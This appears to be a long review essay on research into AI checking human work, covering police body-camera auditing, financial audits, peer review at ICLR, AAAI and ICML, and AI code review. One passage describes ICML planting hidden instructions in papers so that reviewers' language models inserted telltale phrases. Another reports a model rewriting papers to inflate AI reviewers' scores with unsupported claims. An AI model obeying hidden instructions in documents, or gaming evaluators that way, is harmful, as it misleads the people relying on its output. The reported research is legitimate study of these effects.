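University researchers ran the Truleo trials, but the charitable funder Arnold Ventures supported the work in South Carolina, Colorado and Arizona, and has also given money to Truleo. Heydari, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, recommend independent testing of the product's claimed benefits, and Arnold Ventures funded their evaluation too. The interim police chief who promoted Aurora's adoption of the software had once worked for Truleo, according to CBS News' *Aurora Police Department getting new AI system to review bodycam footage*.

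The results may still be right. Preregistration limits how freely researchers can choose among results, and Adams has published unfavorable findings about police technology before. His team found that Axon's report-writing software saved officers no time, although Axon had advertised a saving of 82%. But a trial with a different funder and human ratings of conduct would be more convincing than another one scored by Truleo.

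### Who acts on the AI's flags

Supervisors choose which kinds of behaviour Truleo should flag, such as profanity, interruptions or force. They also decide how to respond, because Truleo does not discipline anyone. The police chief in Alameda, California, says he often uses Truleo to send praise.

The trials in Aurora and Richland County give some idea of what the supervisor adds. Adams told Asher that unwanted behaviour fell more when the findings went through a supervisor, while highly professional behaviour rose more when they went straight to the officer. The model would predict the first result, because a supervisor can sanction the officer (S) and think badly of them (M). Findings sent straight to an officer's dashboard are more like coaching, and people in Schlund and Zitek's call-centre scenario objected less to an algorithm meant to help them improve.

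The difference between the two routes is less certain than the overall effect of the AI. If the researchers divided officers evenly, each group had only about 73 people in Aurora and 60 in Richland County. Officers with a dashboard could also check their own grades daily, while the others depended on what their supervisor chose to pass on, so the difference may not come only from who saw the findings. Still, field evidence on human review of AI findings is rare, and these results suggest that such review matters for misconduct.

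AI can also help supervisors use their limited time better. Suppose a squad has 1,000 encounters a week, 10 of them bad, and the sergeant has time to watch 5. The AI flags 50 encounters, including 7 of the bad ones.

| What the sergeant watches | Bad encounters seen per week, on average |
|---|---|
| 5 random recordings | 0.05 |
| 5 of the AI's flags | 0.70 |
| 4 flags and 1 random recording | 0.57 |

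The sergeant sees a bad encounter about once every 20 weeks with random checks and about twice every three weeks with the AI's flags. If the department removed the sergeant, the software would still flag seven bad encounters a week, but nobody would find out which of the 50 flags were right or act on them.

The sergeant still needs to check. *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2026) used AI to analyze New York police footage. The models distinguished lower-level encounters from stops that legally require reasonable suspicion with about 72% to 91% accuracy, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities*. The researchers want oversight teams to use such models to decide which footage to watch first. Using them this way is safer than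 letting the software decide whether an officer broke the law.

A sergeant who watches only flagged recordings will never see the three bad encounters that the AI missed. Officers who have learned the AI's vocabulary could then misbehave in ways it does not flag. If the sergeant uses one of the five viewings for a random recording, the department loses little, as the table shows, and over time it gets an idea of what the software misses.

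Better detection is of little use if supervisors cannot act on it. Philadelphia's policy bars the department from disciplining officers over what a spot check reveals, a rule the police union pushed for. Seattle and Vallejo, California, cancelled their Truleo contracts after union opposition. Seattle's officers had learned from the media that the department was using the software, and their union accused the department of spying. Auditing cannot deter officers who don't know about it, and when they find out, they may regard the reviewer as illegitimate.

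The trials do not show how AI auditing compares with proper human review, because no group of officers received proper human review. A fair comparison would not require people to review all the footage, which would take at least an hour of work for each hour recorded. A department could have the AI review a random 5% of recordings for some officers and a trained person review a random 5% for others, tell both groups the odds of review, and send any findings to the same supervisors. Independent coders would then judge whether conduct had changed.

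Supervisors answer to very few people for how they handle the AI's findings. Truleo's co-founder told ProPublica that the vast majority of its customers will not make the findings public because of pressure from unions and department management. Heydari and colleagues argue that the public should own body-camera footage so that researchers and oversight bodies can analyse it too. At present, a sergeant who ignores a flag usually has to explain that decision only if someone in the same department asks.

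## Company managers and auditors when AI enters the audit

An auditor who ignores an AI's warning may have to explain why to a superior, a regulator or a court, while a police sergeant who does so rarely has to explain it. In a company audit, a manager prepares the company's figures, and an audit team from an outside firm tests them and records its evidence in working papers. A senior auditor reviews those papers, and a regulator (in the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board) inspects the audit firm.

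Researchers have mostly studied how auditors use AI, and less often how managers react to it. The AI in these studies is usually a statistical program that estimates values or flags unusual patterns, though some experiments describe it to participants only as an "AI system". Human auditors remain in charge, so the studies rarely test what would happen if software replaced them.

### When the auditor's figure comes from an AI

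Auditors often tell managers that an asset is worth less than its value in the company's accounts. Managers tend to resist, because a lower value makes the company look worse. In *How do financial executives respond to the use of artificial intelligence*, Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie (2024) tested whether managers resist more when the auditor's figure comes from an AI. They asked 115 senior financial executives to imagine that an auditor wanted to lower the recorded value of their company's patent. For some executives, the auditor's estimate came from human specialists, and for others it came from an AI system. The researchers also varied whether the company had used people or AI to value the patent.

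Executives whose company used AI accepted a larger reduction when the auditor used it too. Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) reports that they moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure than they did for a human estimate, a difference of $1,045,391. When the company relied on people, the auditor's use of AI made no detectable difference. Estep told Goizueta Business School that executives take their own company's use of AI as a sign that the method is acceptable, and so see the auditor's figure as more accurate.

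*The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations* (Godewatta, Phang and colleagues, 2025) found that managers can also react badly to AI evidence. Researchers at Monash University in Australia gave 100 American financial executives a similar patent case, in which the auditor proposed an $8 million reduction. Earlier talks with the auditor had led some executives to expect a reduction of $7 million to $9 million, and others $3 million to $5 million. Before negotiating, the executives stated their first offer, their goal and the most they would accept.

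| Planned concession, in $ millions | AI, as expected | Human, as expected | AI, more than expected | Human, more than expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offer | 4.95 | 3.30 | 3.68 | 4.34 |
| Goal | 6.06 | 4.50 | 4.53 | 5.19 |
| Limit | 6.71 | 5.85 | 5.20 | 6.02 |

Executives conceded more to the AI when the reduction was about what they expected, and more to the human specialists when it came as a shock. This reversal is statistically significant for all three measures. Averaged over the two situations, the limits are almost identical ($5.96 million for the AI and $5.94 million for the humans), so the source could have seemed to make no difference in an experiment that didn't account for expectations.

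Executives who were surprised by the audit's findings rated the AI's evidence as less credible than the specialists' (6.0 against 7.8 out of 10). One wrote that "AI valuation is not a proven method". An audit is most useful when it finds more than the manager expected, and in those cases the AI's evidence carried less weight.

The result needs replication. Among the surprised executives, only the difference in limits is significant by the usual two-sided test. When asked afterwards whether the evidence had come from an AI or from specialists, 27 of the 100 executives answered wrongly. If those who didn't know were guessing, about another 27 guessed correctly, so roughly half may not have noticed the source being tested. The results were similar without the 27 who answered wrongly, but that analysis still included those who guessed correctly.

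Auditors may also discount AI evidence before a manager sees it. Godewatta and colleagues describe an experiment by Commerford and others in which auditors proposed smaller corrections when an AI contradicted the client's estimate than when a human specialist did. A manager could therefore face a more lenient auditor even though the evidence is the same.

### Whether managers misreport less

*Does Artificial Intelligence Deter Artificial Reporting?*, a 2022 accounting conference paper, tested more directly whether managers report honestly before anyone corrects them. Managers could misreport an accounting estimate to reach a bonus target. They misreported less when their auditor used data analytics and AI, and also when the auditor was more independent of the company.

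The researchers conclude that technology can substitute for independence, because both make the auditor seem more objective. An auditor who has become friendly with a client may overlook an optimistic estimate, and managers may doubt that software would do the same. A human carried out the audit in every group, so the study tested adding technology to human auditors rather than replacing them. It also introduced analytics and AI together, so either could have caused the improvement.

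In the Paderborn audit game, people lied about as much to a program as to a human when they knew that both were equally likely to catch them. The managers in the conference experiment may have behaved better because they thought that an auditor with AI was more likely to catch them, which would be a higher p in the first section's model.

Regulators would be unwise to relax their independence rules because of this result. The auditor still chooses how to set up the tool and what to do with its findings, even though the tool itself may have no personal ties.

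### What firms do when investors' software reads their accounts

Software also reads company accounts outside the audit. In *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Cao, Liang and Moon (2023) studied who downloaded American companies' annual reports from the website of the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded more than 50 firms' filings in a day. The machine share of downloads rose from 37.7% in 2004 to 83% in 2016. Many of these machines belonged to hedge funds, which can sell a company's shares but, unlike an auditor, cannot demand an explanation from its managers.

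Machine learning can detect combinations of figures that older methods miss. One traditional formula adds up a firm's warning signs to give a suspicion score. Each unit increase in inventory raises the score by 1.191, and each unit increase in the return on assets lowers it by 0.932. A manager who inflates the return by one unit and inventory by 0.78 therefore leaves the score unchanged. A model that also accounts for how the two figures move together might still flag the manipulation.

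Cao and colleagues measured this kind of misreporting using a machine-learning estimate of the risk that a firm's accounts are wrong. Across 44,528 firm-years, the estimated risk was 10% lower when a firm's machine share was 18 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher.

Such a correlation could have many causes, and they tried to exclude several:

- **Lasting differences between firms.** They compared each firm with itself over time and removed changes that affected all firms in the same year.
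- **Machines preferring firms with good accounts.** They used only the variation in machine readership that they could predict from the number of information technology graduates in the states where a firm's investors had their headquarters. These graduates make it easier for investors to adopt AI but should have no direct effect on the firm's bookkeeping.
- **A general improvement in honesty.** They checked misreporting that traditional formulas can already detect and found no significant relationship with machine readership. An earlier abstract, *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting*, calls this a falsification test, because a firm that had simply become more honest should have improved on both measures.
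- **Other changes at the same time.** Investors began to receive satellite images of retailers' car parks at different times for different retailers, which gave software another way to check reported sales. Estimated risk fell at the retailers the images covered, compared with those they did not.

The falsification test is the most informative of these, but it relies on the traditional measures showing no fall. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are noisy, so they could have missed a real one. The test based on graduates could be skewed because investors choose which firms to own, and those in technology centres may prefer firms with better accounts.

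Another problem is that the risk estimate's most important inputs include share-price volatility, short selling and the gap between buying and selling prices. Hedge funds that trade on what their machines read could change all of these without any manager changing a figure. Cao and colleagues found no significant link between machine readership and the individual accounting items among the top ten inputs. They infer that the improvement comes from how the inputs interact, but it could also come from the share market.

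The result for actual corrections avoids this problem. Firms with a machine share one standard deviation higher were 9% less likely to withdraw and restate their accounts because of a material error. Closer scrutiny should reveal more errors, so a fall in corrections is good evidence that there were fewer errors, unless managers had become better at hiding them.

The analysis holds total downloads constant, so a higher machine share means fewer downloads by people. This resembles replacing human readers with machines, but human auditors still checked every firm's accounts. Machine readers have also encouraged firms to drop negative words from their filings, as the section on AI assessors described. Cao and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that figures are easier to verify than tone. A manager can replace "loss" with a milder word at no risk, but a false sales figure may conflict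 with the number of cars outside the shop.

### Why less fraud can go with less effort from the auditor

If managers behave better when an AI checks the accounts, auditors have less reason to work hard. *Availability of AI tools and their effect on the auditing process* (Schöndube and Schöndube-Pirchegger, 2025) analyses this with a game between a manager and an auditor. Each firm has either strong or weak internal controls, the checks that make false entries difficult, and the auditor cannot see which. An AI tool looks for anomalies in the accounts and classifies the firm's controls as strong or weak, sometimes wrongly. The auditor then decides how thoroughly to audit the firm.

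The following numbers are invented, but they satisfy the model's conditions. A manager gains 10 from a fraud that the auditor misses and loses 10 from one that the auditor catches. Fraud costs the manager another 5 in trouble if controls are strong. Half of all firms have strong controls. An auditor who puts in effort a catches a fraud with probability

1 − e^(−a).

Each unit of effort costs the auditor 10, and each missed fraud costs 100 in lost reputation when somebody else discovers it.

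Without AI, the game settles where auditors catch half of all frauds, which takes an effort of 0.69. If they caught more, no manager would commit fraud, and auditors would have no reason to look for it. If they caught fewer, every manager with weak controls would commit fraud, and auditors would look harder. Managers with strong controls stay honest because they would lose an average of 5 by committing fraud.

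Auditors decide how much effort to put in by comparing the cost of a little more with its benefit. Each extra unit of effort catches a fixed proportion of the fraud still hidden. If a share h of firms still hides a fraud, an extra unit is worth 100 × h and costs 10, so auditors stop when h has fallen to 10%. Out of 1,000 firms, 100 then have a fraud that goes undetected. Auditors catch half of all frauds, so managers commit 200 in total.

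Now suppose that an AI tool classifies 80% of firms correctly. Auditors look lightly at firms it calls strong, where they catch 17% of frauds, and closely at firms it calls weak, where they catch 58%. A manager with weak controls faces the close audit four times in five, so the overall chance of getting caught is still

0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 17% = 50%.

Managers with strong controls usually get the light audit and have only a 25% chance of getting caught. Fraud now breaks even for them too (7.5 − 2.5 − 5 = 0), and some commit it.

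| Per 1,000 firms | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds where controls are weak | 200 | 140 |
| Frauds where controls are strong | 0 | 40 |
| All frauds | 200 | 180 |
| Caught | 100 | 80 |
| Missed | 100 | 100 |
| Auditor's average effort | 0.69 | 0.53 |

The number of missed frauds stays the same because the AI changes neither how burdensome effort is for auditors nor the penalty for missing a fraud. Auditors still stop looking when 10% of firms are hiding a fraud. Total fraud falls because a light audit makes sense only if few of the firms receiving it are cheating. If many were, auditors would look harder.

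In the model, the probability of detecting actual fraud falls, in this example from 50% to 44%, although according to the paper's abstract it remains the same. The amount of fraud that nobody catches does remain the same, so an investor who relies on audited accounts is no safer from hidden fraud than before, even though there is less fraud overall. The 40 frauds at well-controlled firms are also new. They occur because managers know that a reassuring classification makes the auditor relax.

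The result depends on the AI only sorting firms and not helping to find fraud. If it also made each unit of audit effort twice as effective, missed frauds would fall from 100 to 50 and average effort would fall to 0.26, so lower effort does not by itself mean worse auditing. Schöndube and Schöndube-Pirchegger cite a study by Law and Shen in which auditors who used AI assessed internal controls more accurately and made fewer mistakes about whether a company could stay in business. Real tools may therefore do better than the one in the model. But some real managers will try to disguise their data to fool the AI, which managers in the model cannot do.

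The penalty for missing a fraud matters as much as the tool. Suppose auditors can partly blame the AI for a failure, so their penalty for each missed fraud falls from 100 to 80. They then stop looking when 12.5% of firms hide a fraud. Missed frauds rise to 125 and total fraud to 225, more than without AI. In this example, a 10% drop in the penalty is enough to cancel the AI's reduction in total fraud.

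Research by Libby and Witz, cited by Godewatta and colleagues, gives some reason to expect such a fall. Jurors held an auditor's conflict of interest against the auditor less when the audit had used AI. That could be fair if the AI made the audit more objective. But to preserve the deterrent, regulators would have to hold audit firms as responsible for fraud their software missed as for fraud their staff missed.

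Auditors may also be able to adjust the tool to suit themselves. Setting it to recognise every weak firm sends more firms to a close audit, which takes more effort. Setting it to recognise every strong firm does the opposite. In the researchers' numerical example, the setting that requires the least effort from the auditor is not the one that minimises fraud. It reduces effort by about 3% and raises fraud only from 33.94% to 34.02%. The conflict could be larger with other numbers, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether an auditor had chosen the right setting.

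### When the auditor's own reviewer is further away

Auditors' own work is also reviewed, and firms changed how they review it long before they had AI. Senior auditors who used to sit down with a junior colleague began to read electronic work papers elsewhere and send comments. *Electronic versus face-to-face review* (Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield, 2004) compared auditors who expected a face-to-face review, an electronic review or no review.

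Auditors who expected to meet their reviewer made better judgements, felt more accountable and relied less on the previous year's papers, though they took longer. Auditors who expected an electronic review generally did not differ from those who expected none, even though a human reviewer was going to read their work. This doesn't prove that electronic review had no effect, but knowing that someone would look at the work later made little difference.

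Remote review also makes poor work harder to recognise, so weaknesses can get past the reviewer. As the section on AI assessors described, auditors who expect a remote review tend to prepare poorer workpapers. *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation* (Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel, 2007), an earlier version of the study discussed there, reports that reviewers neither noticed the difference nor compensated for it.

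A more distant reviewer can make auditors less likely to tailor their work to the reviewer's views. Auditors often know what their supervisor thinks. *The Effect of Review Mode and Reviewer Preference on Auditors' Performance* (Duh, Lin and Liao, 2016) cites evidence that supervisors give better ratings to subordinates who agree with them. In the paper's experiment, 78 auditors investigated a client's explanation for a change in the money its customers owed. Before a face-to-face review, auditors with a sceptical supervisor looked for more evidence against the explanation than auditors with a trusting one. This difference was smaller when the review was by e-mail.

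Distance seems to have made the auditors' search for evidence less slanted, but their final judgements still leaned towards the supervisor's view however the review took place. This suggests that an AI reviewer, by reducing social pressure, could improve some of an auditor's work while making other parts more careless. Auditors might also slant their evidence towards what they think the AI prefers, as job applicants do.

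All the reviewers in these experiments were human. No published study seems to compare auditors who expect an AI to review their papers with auditors who expect a human reviewer. Adding just one group with an AI reviewer to Brazel and colleagues' experiment would show whether auditors treat an AI like a distant colleague or like no reviewer at all.

### Whether the next person stops trying

The auditor in the game sensibly puts less effort into firms that look safe and more into those that do not. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, predict a more general loss of motivation, because auditors who hand a task to a language model will feel less in control, learn less and have less contact with colleagues. They expect this loss to carry over to the next task, even if that task doesn't involve AI.

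Two proposed experiments would have auditors either estimate a bank's likely loan losses themselves or have the AI do it. No results have been reported yet. In the first experiment, junior auditors would then take a reasoning test and answer questions about their motivation. In the second, more senior auditors would then do a separate audit task, some of them after ranking reasons to enjoy their work. If having the AI make the estimate harms later work by lowering motivation, the ranking should help most after the AI has done the first task.

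The two explanations call for different remedies. If auditors cut back only where the AI reports low risk, a firm can fully audit a small random sample of those clients to see what the AI missed. If using AI makes auditors less careful in general, random checks of low-risk clients will not find the resulting mistakes, which could be anywhere in the audit.

The reviewer's own accountability may help in either case. *The Effect of Process Accountability on the Evaluation of Audit Evidence*, a dissertation, reports an online experiment with practising auditors. Reviewers who had to justify how they reached their conclusions found more errors and agreed less readily with the person who prepared the papers. Normal audit review at the time held people accountable only for the outcome.

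Holmstrom and Peters say that inspectors will need to examine how auditors supervise papers written by AI. An inspector could ask a senior auditor which of the tool's conclusions they checked and how, even when the final audit opinion was correct. If the only evidence is the senior auditor's approval, the inspector cannot tell whether anyone checked the conclusions.

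## Scientific reviewers whose reports are checked by AI

Peer reviewers, who advise journals and conferences on which papers to accept, seldom have to defend their conclusions as a senior auditor may have to when questioned by an inspector. Most are anonymous volunteers, and editors have little time to check their reports against the papers. Authors at one 2023 computational linguistics conference flagged 12.9% of the reviews they received as poor, mainly for vague, superficial criticism.

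In late 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, used language models to check its reviewers' reports. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of these checks covering nearly 45,000 reviews.

### Private comments that reviewers could ignore

The tool checked reports for three faults: vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a report, the tool posted three or four comments on average, which only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see. The comments played no part in decisions about papers, and reviewers could ignore them.

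Nearly all the tool's comments were requests for more detail. The tool rarely flagged a review for misreading a paper, because it had to support any such claim with a quotation. It therefore checked how reviewers expressed their criticisms more than whether the criticisms were right.

| | Selected for AI feedback | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Average words added to the review | 21 | 7 |
| Reviewers who changed a score before the discussion | 8.1% | 7.5% |
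| Average length of authors' replies, in words | 855 | 807 |
| Average length of reviewers' answers, in words | 116 | 110 |
| Reviewers who changed a score during the discussion | 31.7% | 30.6% |

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reports that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison leaves out 3,521 selected reports that received no comments, mostly because they needed none, so it slightly overstates the tool's effect. Even if reviewers revised none of those, the rate among all selected reports would be 22.4%, more than twice the control group's.

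The evidence on quality is weaker. Two researchers compared original and revised reports without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision in 89 of 100 cases. But those cases came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the tool's comments, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that people who rate reviews are biased by length. In one of their examples, the reviewer copied word for word two questions the tool had suggested. This gave the paper's authors something specific to answer, but the reviewer may not have thought any harder about the paper.

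Average scores and acceptance rates did not change significantly. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the ICLR organisers' summary, treats this as consistent with the tool's purpose, which was to improve the discussion, not to argue for or against papers.

No group received comments from a person, so this is an addition comparison. Reviewers faced no sanction (S) for ignoring the comments, and little embarrassment (M) unless a programme chair looked. Those who revised may simply have learned something useful, such as which of their remarks were unclear. The trial measured what people did after the check, whereas Tetlock's experiments measured how people thought when they expected to justify themselves. Reviewers in both groups wrote their first drafts without knowing whether the tool would comment, so comparing those drafts could not show whether expecting a check makes people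 more careful. To test replacement, the organisers could have had a human editor approve and sign the same comments for some of the reviewers.

### Whether reviewers felt helped, second-guessed or watched

Soon after the trial, Chen, Zhong and colleagues surveyed 51 of the conference's reviewers who had used the tool, and interviewed nine of them (*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, 2026). The reviewers rated the comments 4.5 for relevance and 4.2 for usefulness on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. Only the relevance rating is significantly above neutral.

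Some reviewers found the tool helpful, and one said it had reminded him to be polite and to suggest experiments the authors could run. Others felt second-guessed. One reviewer, who refused to reopen a finished draft, said "It's like a critic" and added that senior colleagues might ask why an expert needed to be told. This resembles Tetlock's finding that people who have already committed themselves look for reasons why they were right. More experienced reviewers were also less likely to revise their reports, but Chen and colleagues tested several such relationships, and this one could be due to chance (p = 0.037).

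None of the survey's ten statements was about feeling watched. In the interviews, reviewers complained about generic advice and unwanted criticism, not about surveillance. They did have some reason to think people were involved, because the comments came in an email from an associate programme chair, which began by thanking them for their contribution.

The survey also asked whether the AI made reviewers feel less accountable for their reports. The average answer was 3.63, not significantly different from neutral, and Chen and colleagues conclude that there was no evidence of a loss of accountability. But reviewers who felt no loss should have clearly disagreed, so an average this close to neutral could include a sizeable minority who felt less accountable. The sample was also unusual, since about 57% said they had revised their reports, roughly twice the rate in the trial, and more than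 half had no degree above a master's.

### When an AI writes a review of its own

The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) used a language-model system to write complete reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. Every paper also had at least two human reviewers. The AI's review was clearly labeled and gave no score.

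In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was for finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor problems and to contain mistakes. Authors favoured the AI more strongly than committee members did, perhaps partly because a human reviewer's score could lead to their paper being rejected, while the AI gave no score.

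Only 13.8% of committee members said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, but members may still have worked less hard than before. A reviewer might skip a proof because the AI seemed to have checked it, and still reach the same verdict. The conference could not measure this by comparing papers with and without AI reviews, because every paper that went to full review had one.

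The closest evidence is about reviewers who use language models themselves. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) to a rule that banned language models or one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. Across the 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, average scores differed by 0.002 on a six-point scale, and the senior researchers overseeing the reviews rated the two groups' reviews equally good.

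Allowing reviewers to use a language model therefore did no visible harm, but many reviewers ignored the ban. Detection software classified 48% of reviews written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% of those written with permission, a difference of 13 reviews in 100. If the rule changed only those 13, the trial could have missed an effect of about half a point on each of them.

In the accompanying survey, 67% of reviewers who had used a language model said it reduced their effort, and 76% said it improved their review. Both could be true, since a model can save time on wording. But other people can't easily tell what a reviewer failed to check. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at another conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw that researchers planted in a paper.

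ICML also punished reviewers it caught breaking the ban. Each paper under the ban contained hidden instructions telling a language model to include two unusual phrases in its output. A program used a fixed rule to search the reviews for these phrases, and people verified every match. The conference caught 398 reviewers who had submitted papers of their own, and rejected 497 of those papers.

This sanction is severe, but reviewers who broke the ban were unlikely to be caught. The check flagged about 1.5% of reviews written under the ban, while 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, even though the survey had excluded those caught. The check also didn't measure how carefully a review was written, so it could catch someone who uploaded a paper to polish a thorough review and miss someone who wrote three careless sentences unaided.

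### Uniform reviews and papers polished for the machine

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) argues that current AI systems should not write reviews, partly because their reviews are too alike. The researchers had AI systems review 60 papers from ICLR 2026 and measured how similar the texts were, on a scale where 1 means identical in content and style. Reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88 when AI systems wrote them and 0.81 when people did. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in one model's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrase in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

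The difference was much smaller among the reviews the conference received. Similarity between reviews of different papers averaged 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. Reviewers may have used AI to help with some of the rest, which would hide part of the gap.

AI scores correlated more closely with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). Agreement isn't a fault in itself, since accurate reviewers would also agree. But AI scores also predicted the conference's acceptance decisions less well than human scores did. This is partly because human scores help determine those decisions. Papers also had more human reviews than AI ones, which makes the human average less noisy.

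The researchers also tested whether authors could raise the score an AI gave their paper without improving the research. They gave a language model each paper and its AI review, and told it to rewrite the text. This cost about 25 cents a paper and involved no new experiments. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most changes were stylistic, such as using words like "robust" and "consistent" more often, but some added interpretations that the results did not support.

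Human reviewers might also reward polish, and the experiment does not show whether these rewrites would have swayed them. But Baumann and colleagues point out that a trick that works on one human reviewer may fail on the next, whereas their rewrites worked on all three models they tried. If such a model replaced human reviewers, authors would have more reason to tailor their writing to AI, as job applicants already do, and less reason to do the research carefully.

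### The case for an official AI review

In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026) note that reviewers already use AI in secret, and propose that each journal provide one AI review of every submission. Authors would reply to it, and human reviewers would then see the paper, the AI's review and the reply. The AI could not recommend acceptance or rejection. Unlike secret use, this would let the journal measure how much the AI influences reviewers.

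Their mathematical model treats a review as a noisy estimate of a paper's quality. Human reviewers' errors partly cancel out when the editor averages their reports, but an error in the AI's review reaches every reviewer who reads it. If reviewers give the AI's opinion a weight w, the variance of the final estimate is

w² × A + (1 − w)² × B,

where A is the variance of the AI's error and B is the variance of the human average. In the researchers' first example, w is 0.2 and A is 2, which makes the AI less accurate than a single human reviewer. The journal also goes from three human reviewers to two, who share the same total time. B is then 0.598, and the variance is

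0.04 × 2 + 0.64 × 0.598 = 0.463,

slightly better than the 0.476 from three humans without AI. The same formula gives two further cases that separate adding the AI from removing a person.

| Reviewers, with the same total human time | Variance (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Three humans | 0.476 |
| Two humans | 0.598 |
| Two humans and the AI | 0.463 |
| Three humans and the AI | 0.385 |

All of the improvement comes from adding the AI, and removing the third human reverses most of it. The example ignores the time each person spends reading a paper, so a journal short of reviewers may still prefer the third row.

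The example also assumes that the AI does not make people work less. If the two remaining reviewers each spent 9% less time, the gain would disappear. Three reviewers with the AI could each spend 36% less time before the journal did worse than it had without AI. With two reviewers, the gain also disappears if they give the AI's opinion a weight above about 0.31.

Bhargava and colleagues say they do not know whether reviewers would become complacent. They cite research in which people adopted an algorithm's mistakes on tasks they could do perfectly alone, partly because they felt uncomfortable contradicting a system with official backing, which a journal's own AI would also have. They suggest testing for complacency by withholding the AI's review from some reviewers at random.

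### Letting humans and AI check each other

Among AAAI committee members, 47% said the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find, and 49% said it had missed points a human would probably have caught. These results are the best argument for having AI and human reviewers check each other. For example, an AI can show a reviewer where the paper already answers their question, and the reviewer can point out that the AI's main objection is trivial.

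A reviewer who reads the AI's review before writing a report may repeat its errors or, like the auditor in the game, look less closely where it reports no problems. A reviewer who reads it after submitting a report has formed an independent opinion but may defend it. A conference could accept that risk by showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they submit a report, then giving the editor both the original and the revised versions. The editor could then ask why a criticism had disappeared, or why a reviewer had ignored a correction. The reviewer would therefore answer to the editor for how they used the AI's comments, which reviewers in the ICLR trial did not have to do. Some of the people Chen and colleagues interviewed wanted similar scrutiny, such as alerting editors when a reviewer gives a low score with only a few words of explanation.

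Mutual checking also requires human reviewers to write their own reviews. When a reviewer submits a language model's text as their own, the conference's AI is checking another AI's work, and the two may well make the same mistakes.

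## Programmers and AI laboratories when an AI reviews the code

Scientific conferences still expect people to write their own reviews, but many software teams let one language model write a change to a program and another review it. A person may then do little more than approve the result. In the past, a colleague would have read the change first, and engineers say this did more than catch mistakes.

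### How a colleague reviews a change

Programmers on a team rarely edit the shared code directly. An author changes a copy and submits a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code. The author or a software tool then picks one or more reviewers. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) divides the reviewer's work into four stages: finding out what the change is for, inspecting it, discussing it with the author, and deciding whether to merge it into the shared code. Reviewers comment on particular lines, and the author may revise the change several times before the reviewers approve it.

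Code review used to be more formal. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM introduced inspection meetings with assigned roles, and reported that they could find up to 80% of errors before testing. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), later studies found that people spotted most defects while preparing alone, so teams gradually replaced the meetings with written comments. Those studies counted the defects reviewers found, but did not examine whether programmers wrote better code when they expected a meeting, though auditors did better work when they expected to meet their reviewer in person.

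Written review still puts the author's reputation at stake. Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025), in *Accountability in Code Review*, cite research showing that poor code lowers colleagues' opinion of its author, and that this opinion carries over into later reviews. The reviewer also has something to lose. One engineer told the researchers, speaking of having approved a change, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author."

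In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), Alami, Cassee and colleagues compare code review to a social contract in which engineers expect colleagues to correct them and correct colleagues in return. One engineer said that people who criticised his code had spent time helping him, so it was only fair to keep an open mind. If an AI replaces the reviewer, the programmer no longer faces a person with a stake in the change. The team also loses a second person who could explain why the change was merged.

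### What engineers say about answering to a language model

*Accountability in Code Review* began with interviews of 16 engineers about why they felt accountable for the quality of their code. They named personal standards, professional integrity, pride and reputation. In the first section's model, reputation belongs to M, the harm from others' bad opinion, and the other three belong mostly to L, the burden on one's conscience.

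In February 2024, the researchers held four online focus groups with 23 freelance engineers. In the first hour, participants played roles such as junior developer or team lead and reviewed code the researchers supplied. In the second hour, they discussed ChatGPT's reviews of code that 18 of them had written.

Participants talked about holding each other accountable when colleagues reviewed their code, but that shared responsibility disappeared when ChatGPT did the reviewing. One participant expected less accountability because "there is no reputation in the game", and another said praise from a machine would bring less joy. A third participant might ignore ChatGPT's suggestions unless they concerned a very big problem. All the participants used language models daily, and many praised the quality of the reviews, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain these reactions. But some pointed out that ChatGPT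 could not see the rest of the program, which is a good reason to take any reviewer less seriously, human or not.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The human review always came first, and the two reviews covered different code. The moderator asked participants directly how review by a language model would affect their standards and reputation, and they answered in front of other engineers. Participants described how they thought they would behave, and nobody counted the defects in their code.

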